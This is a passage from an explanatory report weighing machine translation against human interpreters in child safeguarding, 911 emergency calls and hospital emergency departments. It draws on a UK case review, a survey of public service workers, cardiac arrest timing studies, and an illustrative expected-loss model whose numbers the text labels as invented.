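| A health visitor calls after the birth | A Mandarin interpreter, because of a booking mistake | The health visitor couldn't complete the visit |
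| She has an urgent healthcare appointment | No interpreter; the doctor's practice asked patients to bring a friend | She went without a professional interpreter |
| A service offers her counselling | A male interpreter, although she had asked for a woman | She gave up the counselling |

The Barking and Dagenham Post reported that interpreters were available for only five of nine meetings between services and the mother. She had no complaint about some of the areas she lived in, and called the interpreting in Croydon very good, even though the Mandarin mistake happened there. She said things went wrong after she moved to Redbridge.

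Google Translate accounts for two of the five failures in the table. Translation software has improved since 2016 and would probably handle a short text message in Vietnamese better today. In the other three, interpreting services sent the wrong interpreter or none. A policy reserving these conversations for human interpreters would not have helped in those cases, because the staff already meant to use one.

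It is hard to say what better interpreting would have changed. In July 2017 the mother was able to tell a GP that she had postnatal depression and suicidal thoughts. The GP wrongly assumed that children's social care already knew the family and made no referral. The Home Office, which was handling her asylum claim, lost track of mother and baby for 10 of the 11 months of the baby's life. Interpreting could not have fixed either mistake. But a health visitor in Redbridge never fully understood the family's needs because there was no interpreter. The review concludes only that communication barriers had the potential to make the mother more vulnerable and so put her child at risk as well, not that an interpreter would have saved the baby.

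Some of the mother's trouble involved language that no policy would reserve for a human interpreter. A cash machine kept the card she used to access her asylum allowance, and she couldn't read the message on the screen. She relied on donations to feed herself and the baby until she got a new card. A translation app might have helped her read the message. About five months later she looked for work and began leaving the baby with a sitter she found through a Vietnamese online group. The review suggests that she did this because of poverty.

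The review's recommendations also leave some room for machine translation. One of the 19 is that advice to parents on crying and sleepless babies should be accessible in every community language. The review gives the example of one borough whose website had a Google Translate facility, which made the advice available in Vietnamese, while two others did not appear to have one. Such advice was relevant to this case because the babysitter, who said that the baby had needed holding "all the time", shook her in mounting frustration.

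But a web page, like a leaflet on detained patients' rights, rarely changes, and it is easy to have a professional translate it. If translation software dropped the "never" from "never shake a baby", every Vietnamese-speaking parent who used the page would get the wrong advice. Vieira sees very few good reasons for machine-translating static, reusable information that isn't urgent. Machine translation would still be better than an English-only page, provided someone who knew the language had checked it.

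### A survey of public service workers

The worker who texted Baby T's mother through Google Translate was doing something common. Between February and April 2024 Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, surveyed 2,520 professionals in healthcare, social care, legal services, the police and the emergency services. A third had used machine translation at work. The other percentages describe only those users:

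| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had used machine translation at work | 829 of 2,520 | 33% |
| Had used it in frontline or public-facing work | 649 of 829 | 78% |
| Had used it to speak aloud with someone in the same place | 467 of 829 | 56% |
| Had used a personal device | 479 of 829 | 58% |
| Had used Google Translate | 797 of 829 | 96% |
| Said workplace training had never mentioned it | 599 of 829 | 72% |

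The 33% is a minimum for this group. When first asked, 998 people, or 40%, said they had used machine translation for work. Vieira counted only those who also gave valid answers to a longer questionnaire, and excluded 76 responses that left doubt about what the person had understood. Some of these respondents seemed to be describing services that connect callers to a human interpreter.

Vieira's 2025 slides, *Critical Language Barriers*, label the training figure "no training", but the question was whether any workplace training had mentioned automatic translators. A further 63 users (8%) said they had never received any workplace training. In total, about 80% had received no training that covered the tools, so the slide slightly understates the problem. Only 11% remembered training that mentioned them.

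Users could choose several answers, and 66% had used a device from their employer, so the 58% does not mean that most relied entirely on their own phones. It is more worrying for safeguarding that 19% had used a device belonging to the person they were talking to, because an abusive partner might check it.

Vieira recruited the participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, so they are not a random sample of public service workers. About 80% worked in health or social care. The users included 33 people who listed their job as social worker and 17 who listed police officer, too few to say much about either profession. The percentages also cover everything from reading a letter to questioning a suspect. One social worker reported using machine translation to communicate with foreign nationals "over safeguarding issues", but the survey can't show how often this happens.

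### Why staff turn to the app

Unreliable human interpreting services were one of the main reasons staff used machine translation. A nurse told Vieira that professional interpreters "have to be booked and rarely match the times" when staff need them. After their connection to a remote interpreter crashed, staff in an operating theatre used machine translation to help a woman position herself on the table. Another respondent said it could take ten minutes just to find a cordless handset to call an interpreter.

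Social workers often wait for an interpreter in the family's home. When one fails to turn up, Bethany rings the telephone service and can spend twenty minutes on hold in the living room. She uses Google Translate for a single important word when she thinks the family has missed it, but not for whole conversations.

Interpreters who did turn up were not always good enough. Jane, who chairs child protection conferences, remembered at least two at which the minute taker, who spoke the family's language, interrupted because the interpreter was leaving out important information. Minute takers are not supposed to do this, but Jane allowed it because a mistake could have had legal consequences.

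Josie trusted some interpreters so little that she used Google Translate as a second opinion. She thought they might gloss over sexual abuse out of embarrassment, and she needed parents to understand, for example, that a certain person must not be alone with the children. Her worry is reasonable, given the rape case that police dropped, but the app is a weak check because she can't tell which version is right when it differs from the interpreter's. A second interpreter or a recording would be safer, though neither is as quick.

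The most persuasive example of using machine translation came from Rudo, who went with the police to arrest a parent for hitting a child and leaving a significant bruise. The parent spoke no English, and the arrest was too sudden for anyone to book an interpreter. The telephone service took thirty to forty minutes to find one. In the meantime, Rudo used Google Translate to give the parent some idea of what was going on. He also needed to find out whether a friend or relative could look after the child, who would otherwise go into temporary foster care. He thought that knowing what was happening calmed people down, and said he would have found it very difficult to manage without the app.

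Much of this was simple information that the parent could hear again once the interpreter joined. Arranging care for the child was more serious, since a mistranslated answer could send the child to the wrong adult, but Rudo could ring the person named or wait for the interpreter to confirm. Asking how the child got the bruise would have been much riskier. The reply might have become the parent's first recorded account, and the Afghan parents' case shows how hard such an account can be to correct. Rudo used the app in a similar way on another occasion, during a two-hour wait for a Vietnamese interpreter.

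Almost all the social workers said they used machine translation only for this sort of gap. They avoided it for formal assessments, partly because of how it would look in court. Megan said judges always ask how she explained things to the family, and if she answered "Google Translate", the family could easily say they had not understood. But Joanne once used Google Translate at an airport while assessing whether a new arrival was under 18, because no interpreter was available. She felt it worked well enough to establish what the person was claiming, and further assessment was due.

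Managers gave them little help deciding where the boundary should be. Anesu described advice on machine translation as a "company whisper". She had recently sent a client a machine-translated text and then messaged a colleague to ask whether that was all right.

### Satisfied users and errors they could not see

Of the 829 machine translation users in the survey, 81% agreed that it had worked well for their purposes, and only 11% thought it involved more risks than benefits. This is good evidence that the tools were convenient and that conversations usually carried on, but Vieira recognises that it is poor evidence of accuracy. English was the first language of 93% of the users, and few spoke Polish, the language they most often needed.

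Vieira also found no case in which machine translation had directly caused a death or anything similarly serious. This is some evidence that such disasters are not both frequent and obvious, since a few of the 829 users would probably have mentioned one. But even if every user had noticed and reported any disaster, the rate could still be as high as roughly one user in 280. When researchers observe no events among *n* people, the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/829. Many users would not have noticed a disaster. A child who stays in a dangerous home because a disclosure was mistranslated may come to harm months later, and nobody may connect the harm with the app.

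This also affects how social workers compared apps with interpreters, because they could see when an interpreter failed to turn up, talked over them or took a family's side, but had much less chance of noticing a fluent mistranslation by either. The errors in the Afghan parents' case and in Jane's conferences came to light because somebody else who knew the language heard the conversation or checked the record. When a social worker uses an app alone with a family, there is usually no such person.

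Users sometimes notice when a translation fails. Megan had to use the general Arabic setting with people who spoke Sudanese Arabic, and realised it wasn't working when they couldn't answer a simple question about whether she could visit the next day instead. If they had nodded politely, she would have had little reason to doubt the translation.

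## Emergency calls and departments: what systems in use show

Emergency calls are the strongest argument against reserving every risk-to-life conversation for human interpreters, because the patient may die while the call taker waits for one. A social worker who doubts a translation can often arrange another visit. Several call centres for 911, the American emergency number, already use translation software. Most accounts of how well it works come from officials and suppliers, but researchers have measured the delays it is meant to reduce.

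### An emergency call in another language

Suppose a man calls 911 in Spanish because his wife has collapsed, and the call taker speaks only English. The call taker has to identify his language, connect an interpreter, find out where he is and whether his wife is breathing, and talk him through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives.

Most American call takers will recognise Spanish, but they may not be able to tell Dari from Farsi or Vietnamese from Mandarin. If they ask for the wrong interpreter, they have to start again. Language-detection software could save time, but it can also misidentify the language, especially from a few shouted words.

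Connecting an interpreter to an emergency call takes time. Jefferson Public Radio (2014) reported that a dispatcher in Salem, Oregon, clicked a speed-dial button to bring one into a call. The button only reaches the interpreting company, whose interpreters may work from home halfway across the country and also take calls for banks and schools. *The Effect of Language Barriers on Dispatching EMS Response* (Meischke, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) timed 79 interpreted calls in King County, Washington. On average, 110 seconds passed before the call taker reached the company, and another 49 before the interpreter came on the line. Much of the 49 seconds was spent exchanging identification numbers.

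Some centres connect interpreters much faster. New York's fire department took 17 seconds on average, according to *How to Break the 9-1-1 Language Barrier* (Kolb, 2015). A slow centre could therefore save a good deal of time by fixing its telephone procedure, without replacing human interpreters.

Callers don't always wait for an interpreter. Kolb describes a case in Albuquerque one night in November 2014, when a woman with a gunshot wound to the head staggered into a restaurant. A Spanish speaker called for help, and the call taker asked her to hold while she contacted the interpreting line. The line answered about 30 seconds later, but the caller hung up. An English speaker had called four seconds before the Spanish speaker and given the address, and the woman survived.

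The address is usually the most urgent information, and it is hard to translate because it consists mostly of names and numbers. Sanko, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, reviewed 597 cardiac arrest calls in Los Angeles. Call takers had difficulty identifying the address in about 41% of calls from people with limited English proficiency, compared with 10% of other calls. An interpreter can ask the caller to spell a street name. A translation program may replace an unfamiliar name with a common word that sounds similar, or translate a name that should stay unchanged. A strong accent, a bad line or relatives shouting in the background make these errors more likely.

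Call takers don't always need the whole story before sending help. In King County, the rule was to send a basic ambulance crew as soon as they had confirmed the address. In 45% of the 79 interpreted calls, the first crew had left before the call taker reached the interpreting company. A widely used set of dispatch rules also includes a code for callers whose language nobody in the centre understands. Kolb explains that under this code, the centre sends a response immediately while the call taker looks for an interpreter.

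The call taker still has to find out how serious the emergency is. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, but the patient may gasp for a while, and a frightened husband could describe this as breathing. So she needs to know whether the breathing is normal. If an interpreter or a program translates "not normally" as "normally", she may not realise that the patient needs chest compressions.

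If the call taker does realise, she gives instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which involves pushing hard and fast on the chest, sometimes with rescue breaths. The exact wording can matter. The review *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* cites research in which 97% of callers agreed when the call taker told them what they were going to do, but only 43% agreed when she asked if they wanted to. The caller may not cooperate if an interpreter softens an instruction into a question, as the interpreter in Lausanne softened a psychiatrist's question, or if a program chooses a politer verb.

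Counting the compressions aloud is harder still. An interpreter may not know that "one, two, three" sets the rhythm and may repeat the numbers too slowly. An app that waits several seconds before translating can't keep a rhythm, although the call taker could play a metronome, which needs no translation.

### How much time a language barrier costs

Three studies have timed cardiac arrest calls with and without a language barrier. *Bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Bradley, Fahrenbruch and colleagues, 2011) followed 971 patients in King County. *I'm sorry, my English not very good* (Perera, Birnie and colleagues, 2021) compared 50 Australian calls with a language barrier to 100 without one. Sanko and colleagues studied Los Angeles calls before and after the city's fire department introduced a simpler script. The table gives median times from the start of the call, first for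 callers with a language barrier and then for other callers.

| Study | Callers with a language barrier | Seconds to recognise cardiac arrest | Seconds to start CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley and colleagues, 2004 to 2008 | 57 | 84 against 50 | 237 against 163 |
| Perera and colleagues, 2019 | 50 | 103 against 85 | 206 against 164 |
| Sanko and colleagues, old script, 2014 | 26 | 175 against 104 | 264 against 231 |
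| Sanko and colleagues, new script, 2015 | 35 | 102 against 70 | 200 against 179 |

The studies define the start of CPR slightly differently, and the Los Angeles times cover only callers who began compressions on the call taker's instructions (7 with limited English under the old script and 22 under the new one). But the differences are all in the same direction. In King County, patients were also less likely to get bystander CPR if the caller had limited English (64% against 78%).

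The true gap may be larger than in the King County figures, because the study included only calls in which the call taker suspected a cardiac arrest. It would have missed any patient whose caller could not make the collapse understood in English.

These figures show the effect of the language barrier, not of the interpreter. Meischke and colleagues tried to separate the two in their study of all medical calls. They matched 272 calls that had a language barrier with 272 that did not, and 367 of these calls had usable times. Without a barrier, a basic crew was on its way after a median of 55 seconds. Compared with those calls, calls with limited English alone took about 10 seconds longer, and calls with an interpreter took about 52 seconds longer. For the advanced crews that treat life-threatening cases, the added time was 33 seconds with limited English alone and 118 seconds with an interpreter.

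Interpreters may not have caused all of this delay. Call takers used them in only 29% of the calls with a language barrier, probably the ones they understood least, and those calls might have been slow anyway.

A randomised experiment gets round this problem. Meischke, Ike and colleagues (2014), in *Delivering 9-1-1 CPR Instructions to Limited English Proficient Callers*, recruited 139 Spanish and Chinese speakers over the age of 40. Bilingual assistants told each of them that a relative, played by a manikin, had collapsed and was not breathing. The participants then rang a mock 911 line, where a former call taker opened an envelope to find out how to handle the call:

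| Method | Average time to first compression |
|---|---|
| Standard script in English | 176 seconds |
| English script that she could rephrase | 168 seconds |
| Telephone interpreter | 288 seconds |

Using an interpreter added nearly two minutes, even though the call taker began connecting one at her second question. She told the interpreters it was a test, so they may have felt less urgency, which may explain some of the delay. Still, 94% of the participants who had an interpreter said they understood the instructions better with one.

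Better understanding did not clearly produce better CPR. Participants with an interpreter pushed 27 millimetres deep on average, against 19 for those given the standard script, but the difference could have been due to chance, and both groups fell well short of the required 38 millimetres. The interpreter group also pushed more slowly. A translation program might keep most of the benefit of hearing instructions in one's own language without the wait for an interpreter. The experiment did not test this, but it would be easy to repeat with a machine translation group.

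Two minutes is a serious delay in a cardiac arrest. In *Association between Delays in Time to Bystander CPR and Survival*, Nguyen, Spertus and colleagues (2024) analysed 78,048 witnessed cardiac arrests in the United States in which a bystander gave CPR. The odds of survival were 9% lower when CPR began after two to three minutes, and 27% lower after four to five, than when it began within a minute. If 20 in every 100 patients would survive with CPR in the first minute, about 15 would survive at 27% lower odds. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

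The smaller studies of language barriers do not show a clear effect on survival. In King County, 9% of patients survived when the caller had limited English, compared with 17% for other callers, but chance could explain the gap. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a study of that size had only a 22% probability of detecting such an effect if it existed. Perera and colleagues found no difference in survival after 30 days.

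Los Angeles improved its emergency calls with a new script, without using translation software. The script asked fewer questions, skipped those the caller had already answered, and treated vague answers about breathing as a possible sign of cardiac arrest. Call takers also told callers earlier that help was coming. Among callers with limited English, 22 of 35 gave compressions on the call taker's instructions, up from 7 of 26. Use of the interpreting line barely changed (from 27% to 31%), so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups. Survival did not improve, though the numbers were very small.

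So the delay doesn't justify using software on every call with a language barrier. Many callers know enough English to give an address and follow a short instruction, and a better script may be all they need. Software that starts working immediately could help most with callers who speak no English, because simpler English can't help them.

Some people never call 911. In *Impact of Primary Spoken Language as a Social Determinant of Health*, a pilot survey published in January 2026, nearly three-quarters of the Spanish-speaking respondents expected some problem with calling 911. Besides language, they mentioned immigration status, cost and fear of doing something wrong. In the CPR experiment, 39% of those who got an interpreter had not known that 911 could provide one. Faster translation won't help these people unless they know about it and trust it.

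### American call centres that use AI translation

Orleans Parish in Louisiana, which includes New Orleans, was an early user. According to Route Fifty's *AI-driven 911 translation saves first responders time, money*, the parish first used software that translated only the caller's words. To ask questions, the call taker still had to bring in a commercial interpreting service, which could delay the call by up to a minute. In 2023 the parish adopted a two-way service from Carbyne, which makes emergency call systems. The call taker hears both the caller's voice and the translation, so she can at least tell whether the caller is crying or shouting.

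Parish officials said the new service was up to 70% faster. They did not explain whether this referred to connecting, to sending an ambulance or to the whole call, and "up to" gives only the best case. If they meant the delay of up to a minute, the service could save at most about 42 seconds.

The officials also acknowledged that the software had trouble with the parish's street names, many of which come from French or Creole. Carbyne was still training it on local names and had used a native speaker to check its translations against what callers said. This is the right kind of check, but the supplier carried it out and the report gives no error rate. Karl Fasold, who ran the call centre, said humans would always have to put the words into context. He also said that he and his colleagues had not found a downside, which is hard to reconcile with the trouble over street names.

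Presidio County in western Texas, about an hour from the Mexican border, tested another Carbyne service that shows translations on the call taker's screen. In StateScoop's *How AI-powered live audio translation helps one Texas 911 system respond faster*, dispatch supervisor Monica Sanchez estimated that just connecting to an interpreting service used to take at least a minute. Staff had to call the company, enter a password and explain what they needed, and by then the caller had often hung up or lost track of what was happening.

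Her estimate is believable, since the average in King County was longer. Her view of the translations is weaker evidence. After one month, she called them very accurate but added that the software might not spell correctly. Some misspellings are harmless, but a misspelled street name could send the ambulance to the wrong place. The centre can also match addresses and coordinates, so staff may be able to catch such a mistake. Sanchez said the service had already shortened response times, but she gave no figures.

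In the most recent case, the Northern Middlesex centre, which serves two towns in Massachusetts, announced in August 2026 that it had successfully used a new translation system on a call from a Spanish speaker (NMRECC, 2026). The caller had rung a police department's business line, not 911. The dispatcher types a reply in English and the system speaks it in the caller's language, while the caller's words are translated into audio and text for the dispatcher. Typing removes the risk of mishearing the dispatcher, but it could be slow when someone needs CPR instructions. The centre had been using the system since July and planned to train more staff. The announcement does not include information about accuracy or speed.

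In 2026 DeskOfficer, a company founded the year before, offered its 911Translate service to about 6,000 American call centres, with 100 free minutes a month and a charge of a dollar a minute after that. The service covers over 70 languages, according to Government Technology's *911 Translate Offers (Mostly) Free Call Center Access*. New York's fire department used telephone interpreters 339 times in one month, for an average of just over five minutes each. The free minutes would cover about 19 calls of that length, which could be enough for a small town.

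The company's president, Jamieson Johnson, said people can die because of delays in bringing in an interpreter, and that 911Translate sounds like a native speaker. The first claim is reasonable, given the research on CPR, but a natural voice can make a wrong translation more convincing. DeskOfficer mainly sells software that answers non-emergency calls, and its chief executive said the free offer was meant to make people comfortable with AI. A call centre can't learn from the executives' claims how often the software gets an address wrong, or which of the 70 languages it handles well. Vieira has pointed out that AI is more likely to fail in the languages for which interpreters are hardest to find.

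A centre could answer these questions from its own recordings. Bilingual reviewers could listen to past calls and note how long the call taker took to get the correct address and to learn whether the patient was breathing, and whether any mistranslation changed what help she sent. Reviewing calls with human interpreters in the same way would show whether the minute saved at the beginning is lost to later misunderstandings.

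### A wrong address in Portland

Human interpreters get addresses wrong too. On 12 April 2011, a Spanish-speaking man in Portland, Oregon, called 911 because his wife, 25-year-old Elidiana Valdez-Lemus, was struggling to breathe. The interpreter mistranslated the address and the ambulance went to the wrong place, according to a lawsuit that Green described in *Lawsuit* for the Oregonian. The suit said medics took 26 minutes to reach her. By then she was unconscious and in cardiac arrest, and had not breathed for 14 minutes. She died three days later, after her family took her off life support (Associated Press, 2014).

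The family asked for $3 million, and the defendants included the city, which runs the call centre. The city declined to comment on the case. A spokeswoman for its emergency communications bureau told reporters that call takers needed to press only one button for a Spanish interpreter, and that interpreters were trained and held to "a very high standard", according to Insurance Journal's *Oregon Lawsuit Over Translation That Sent Medics To Wrong Spot* (2014). It is unclear how the lawsuit ended, so the family's claims remain allegations.

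If the allegations are right, a quick connection to a trained interpreter was not enough, though the case does not show that software, particularly software from 2011, would have done better. The case suggests that a call taker should check an address independently, whether a person or software translated it. She could ask the caller to spell the street name or give a nearby landmark, and compare the answer with the phone's location if the system provides it. These checks take a few seconds and would catch many errors by interpreters or software. An address is unusual because the call taker can look it up on a map, whereas she has no similar way to check whether a patient is breathing.

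### The views of call handlers and interpreting companies

In the research that Meischke and colleagues reviewed, call takers' reasons for avoiding telephone interpreters included long connection times, callers who hung up and doubts about the interpreting. In Australia, *Our research*, by Curtin University's resuscitation researchers, reports that telephone interpreting is available but that people in the field don't see it as viable for a cardiac arrest. A rule that reserves these calls for human interpreters may therefore lead to calls in broken English with no interpreting.

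The National Emergency Number Association, the American professional body for 911, wants callers to reach a person. Its vice president, April Heinze, said someone reporting an emergency should hear a reassuring, competent and empathetic human voice, according to the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. She was more open to software during events such as a motorway crash, when hundreds of people ring about the same thing. A computer could answer calls from that area and ask whether the caller had a different emergency.

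Her comments were about who answers the phone, not about translation. With two-way translation, a human call taker still makes the decisions, but a Spanish-speaking caller may hear mainly a synthetic voice. A telephone interpreter provides a human voice in the caller's language, but only after a wait, and a caller who hears only hold music for a minute also gets little reassurance.

The strongest objections come from LanguageLine, which would lose business if emergency centres switched to software. Its *AI & 911 Dispatch* lists background noise, stress, accents, dialects and callers who mix languages as problems for speech recognition. It also warns that software may drop a "not", get names and places wrong, or miss emotional cues. American centres that receive federal money have legal duties to callers with limited English, and the company argues that relying solely on software could breach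 those duties.

Most of these technical objections are plausible. They match weaknesses researchers found in other settings, and Orleans Parish confirmed the one about street names. But LanguageLine gives no results from emergency calls for either software or its own interpreters. Its main error figures come from Kong and colleagues' study of written discharge instructions, which can't show how often a mistranslation during a call would change what the call taker did.

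LanguageLine acknowledges that finding an interpreter can add critical minutes, which is the problem its competitors are trying to solve. It also cites a 2025 survey of 1,379 public safety professionals, published with the National Emergency Number Association, in which 86% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI helping to take calls and translation was among their top priorities. In separate industry research, however, fewer than 5% of emergency centres used automated interpreting or transcription, while 93% relied on human language services. The staff who want help with translation may be right about the need, but their comfort with AI in general is weak evidence that they would trust it to interpret a caller's address.

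### Emergency departments

Interpreting needs become more varied once the ambulance reaches the hospital. Staff may need to know within seconds what a patient has swallowed, while an hour later they may have time to ask how a child got hurt. A telephone interpreter can be awkward in both situations. Someone has to find the phone and move the patient somewhere private, because other patients can hear a loudspeaker through the cubicle curtains. McCourt (2020), in a teaching article for emergency doctors, adds that interpreted consultations often take at least twice as long as usual. An app would avoid the search for a phone, but a tablet that reads a patient's history aloud is no more private than a phone on loudspeaker. A consecutive app also needs time to repeat everything in the other language.

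St James's Hospital in Dublin had 9,382 interpreting assignments in 2025, or about 26 a day across the whole hospital. The Waterford News & Star reported that the vast majority required an interpreter to come in person, although most took less than an hour. Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish together accounted for 70% of assignments. A proper trial would be quite manageable, because the hospital could test a product thoroughly in these five languages and learn how it performs for most patients who need an interpreter.

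The hospital asked IT companies for quotations by 22 July 2026 and planned to choose on cost and functionality. Products had to be easy to use, translate well in a medical context and comply with data protection law. No contract award or trial results were known by early December.

Where staff use a translation tool will matter more than which product they choose. St James's has 245 psychiatric beds, so a tablet bought for quick questions could easily end up being used in a suicide risk assessment. Vieira's survey shows how readily this happens. A food service assistant used a translation app to take patients' meal orders, a task that becomes risky if a patient mentions an allergy. Other respondents used translation tools when asking for consent to a procedure or explaining medicines after an operation. They may have had no better option at the time, but these conversations carry more risk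 than the Irish hospital's phrase "quick questions" implies.

Patients sometimes choose a translation app over an interpreter. A sexual health adviser in the survey offered a telephone interpreter to a man who spoke good English but was confused about when to get tested for infections. He declined and asked to use Google Translate to clear up a few points. He could follow most of the conversation and would probably have noticed an absurd translation, so the risk was much lower than for someone who knew no English.

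Hospitals can reduce the risk further by using pre-translated phrases. The Hillingdon Hospitals in west London use CardMedic, a tool with thousands of prepared clinical exchanges in over 50 languages, which also offers live machine translation. Patients can still ask for an interpreter, according to the hospitals' *Additional translation tool supports better patient care*. A nurse could use a prepared question to ask whether the drowsy toddler had vomited and get a nod or a number in reply. If the mother began to explain who had been in the room, the nurse would need live translation or an interpreter. Prepared phrases are safe partly because they leave little room for unexpected answers, so they can't replace an interpreter when someone discloses abuse.

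The same department also has to send patients home with instructions they understand. According to an Imperial College London study of a children's emergency department, professional interpreters are not used consistently at discharge, and staff often give the information in English or through informal translation. Discharge is not usually considered an emergency, but a parent who doesn't understand which symptoms mean a return to hospital may bring the child back too late.

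Emerson's optimism about emergency departments therefore needs some qualification. An app could work well overall in a department, because most of what staff say there is simple and many patients speak a widely used language, and still fail on the few exchanges that decide whether a child is safe. To find out whether it does, a hospital would have to report results for those exchanges separately.

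## Weighing translation errors against delay, and combining machine with human

Even with those results, the hospital would have to decide how many errors to accept in return for a shorter wait. Waiting for an interpreter is a nuisance in some conversations and can be fatal in others. One way to compare the options is by expected loss, the average harm that each would cause over many similar conversations:

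expected loss = (chance of a serious uncaught error × harm from the error) + harm from waiting

Machine translation is the better choice when waiting for a human interpreter would do more harm than the machine's additional errors. Only uncaught errors count, because a mistake that someone corrects a few seconds later usually does little damage.

### Two cases with invented numbers

All the figures in these cases are invented. A serious uncaught error does 100 units of harm. Such errors occur in 10% of machine-translated conversations and 2% of conversations through a qualified interpreter. The expected harm from errors is therefore 10 units per conversation for the machine and 2 for the interpreter, so the machine is the better choice only if it avoids more than 8 units of harm from waiting.

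In a child protection interview, the interpreter is 35 minutes away, about as long as Rudo waited when he went with the police to arrest a parent. Each minute of delay causes 0.05 units of harm, or 1.75 in total. Including the delay, the expected loss is 3.75 for the human and 10 for the machine, so the social worker should wait. On a cardiac arrest call, the wait is only one minute, but it causes 10 units of harm, so the expected loss is 12 for the human and still 10 for the machine.

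Using the machine only until an interpreter joins might do better than either. On the cardiac arrest call, the call handler could use it only to get the address and find out whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. Suppose this adds a 3% chance of a serious uncaught error but cuts the waiting harm from 10 to 4, because the ambulance leaves sooner. In the interview, the interviewer could use it only to find out where the child is and whether anyone is in danger. Suppose this adds a 0.5% chance of a serious uncaught error and cuts the waiting harm from 1.75 to 0.75.

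| Arrangement | Child protection interview | Cardiac arrest call |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 2 + 1.75 = 3.75 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Machine only | 10 | 10 |
| Machine until a human joins | 2 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 3.25 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |

Different inputs would change these results. The next table leaves interim use aside and changes one input at a time:

| Input | The machine wins the interview if this is | The human wins the arrest call if this is |
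|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | over 160 minutes | under 48 seconds |
| Harm per minute of waiting | over 0.23 | under 8 |
| Machine's chance of a serious uncaught error | under 3.75% | over 12% |
| Human's chance of a serious uncaught error | over 8.25% | no possible value (0% only ties) |
| Harm from an error | under 22 | over 125 |

The interview result is fairly secure, since even a two-hour wait would not reverse it. The arrest result could easily change. The human's total would fall below 5 with New York's average connection time of 17 seconds, but would be over 28 with King County's average of 159 seconds. Two call centres with the same software and equally good interpreters could therefore be right to make opposite decisions. Noise and panic could also push the machine's chance of a serious error above 12%.

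Interim use is only slightly better than the alternatives in both cases. On the cardiac arrest call, most of the harm from waiting may come from late chest compressions rather than a late ambulance. If the caller doesn't start compressions until the interpreter joins, the remaining harm from waiting might be 7 instead of 4. The total would then be 12, the same as for the human alone and worse than for the machine alone. Playing CPR instructions that a professional had translated beforehand could avoid this. In the interview, interim use can reduce harm by at most 1.75 units, so it isn't worthwhile if it adds more than a 1.75% chance of a serious uncaught error.

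The interview figures also assume that the child is fairly safe during the wait. If the suspected abuser is in the next room, each minute of waiting could cause far more than 0.23 units of harm, and the social worker may not know this until she asks. The nurse with the drowsy toddler has the same problem. A forty-minute wait may be harmless if the girl is sleepy because it is ten at night, but very dangerous if she is bleeding inside her skull.

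A few questions through the machine can therefore help staff judge how dangerous it is to wait. It is safer to act on alarming answers than on reassuring ones. If, according to the tablet, the girl blacked out, the nurse can ask a doctor about a scan straight away. If, according to the tablet, she did not, the nurse should keep watching her and ask again through the interpreter. A mistranslation is then more likely to lead to an unnecessary scan than a missed injury.

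Comparing a missed disclosure with a minute's delay is uncomfortable, and people will disagree about how much weight to give each. But a hospital that makes everyone wait for an interpreter, or lets everyone use the translation app, makes the same trade-off without writing down its assumptions.

### How errors accumulate

The 2% and 10% in these cases are for whole conversations, whereas most studies count errors in sentences or short passages. In the Georgia State comparison, 4.8% of the interpreters' passages and 33.3% of the app's contained a clinically significant error. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in ten passages would be

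1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

where *p* is the error rate for one passage. This gives 39% for the interpreters and 98% for the app. Ten passages of that length are only about five or six minutes of talk.

Real errors cluster in convoluted passages and with particular interpreters rather than occurring independently, so more conversations will be free of errors than the formula implies, while others will have several. Still, if the figure is anywhere near 39%, even human interpreting depends on people catching and fixing mistakes as they talk. For example, an interpreter may correct herself, or a doctor may ask again when a patient looks puzzled.

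If the people in the conversation caught nine out of ten errors, the chance of at least one uncaught error in ten passages would fall to about 5% with the interpreters and 29% with the app. If they caught only half of the app's errors, the chance with the app would be 84%.

Detecting more errors can therefore help as much as translating better. The hypothetical machine's 10% error rate could mean that it makes a serious error in 20% of conversations and people catch half of them. If people caught 90%, the rate would fall to 2%, the same as the human's, with no change in the translations. Because the machine involves no wait, it would then have the lower expected loss in the interview as well as on the arrest call.

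Fantinuoli proposes that the software itself should start repairs. It would monitor its confidence, weigh the risk of an error against the harm of a delay, and then carry on, hedge, leave something out or ask the speaker to clarify. Under his sample instruction, if a system's confidence in the speech recognition is below 0.75 or its estimate of translation quality is below 0.6, it would paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge, or omit the doubtful words. He presents these thresholds as an illustration that would need testing.

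Omitting doubtful words seems a bad idea in a reserved conversation, because one of them may be "not", and leaving it out would reverse the meaning. Asking the mother to repeat her answer takes a few seconds and is much safer. The proposal also relies on software detecting wrong translations, which has proved difficult.

### Whether people catch machine errors

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two ways of helping doctors judge translations they couldn't read. They gave 65 doctors, none of whom knew Chinese, 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and asked whether they would hand each translation to a patient. The researchers chose many of the sentences because they were likely to be mistranslated.

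The doctors then judged the same sentences again with help. Thirty saw a quality label from a program that compares the English with the Chinese and rates the translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of the meaning, or missing significant parts. The other 35 saw a back-translation, made by running the Chinese back into English with the same translation software.

The quality labels improved the doctors' overall judgement, raising their score from 11.2 to 19.6 on a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. Back-translation made little difference to that score (7.9 to 8.6), but it was much better than the labels at exposing the dangerous errors. For some of the bad translations, the table shows the share of doctors who correctly refused to hand each one over and how bilingual doctors rated its risk.

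| What the English sentence was about | Risk from the translation | Refused with back-translation | Refused with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy, with three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons had drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
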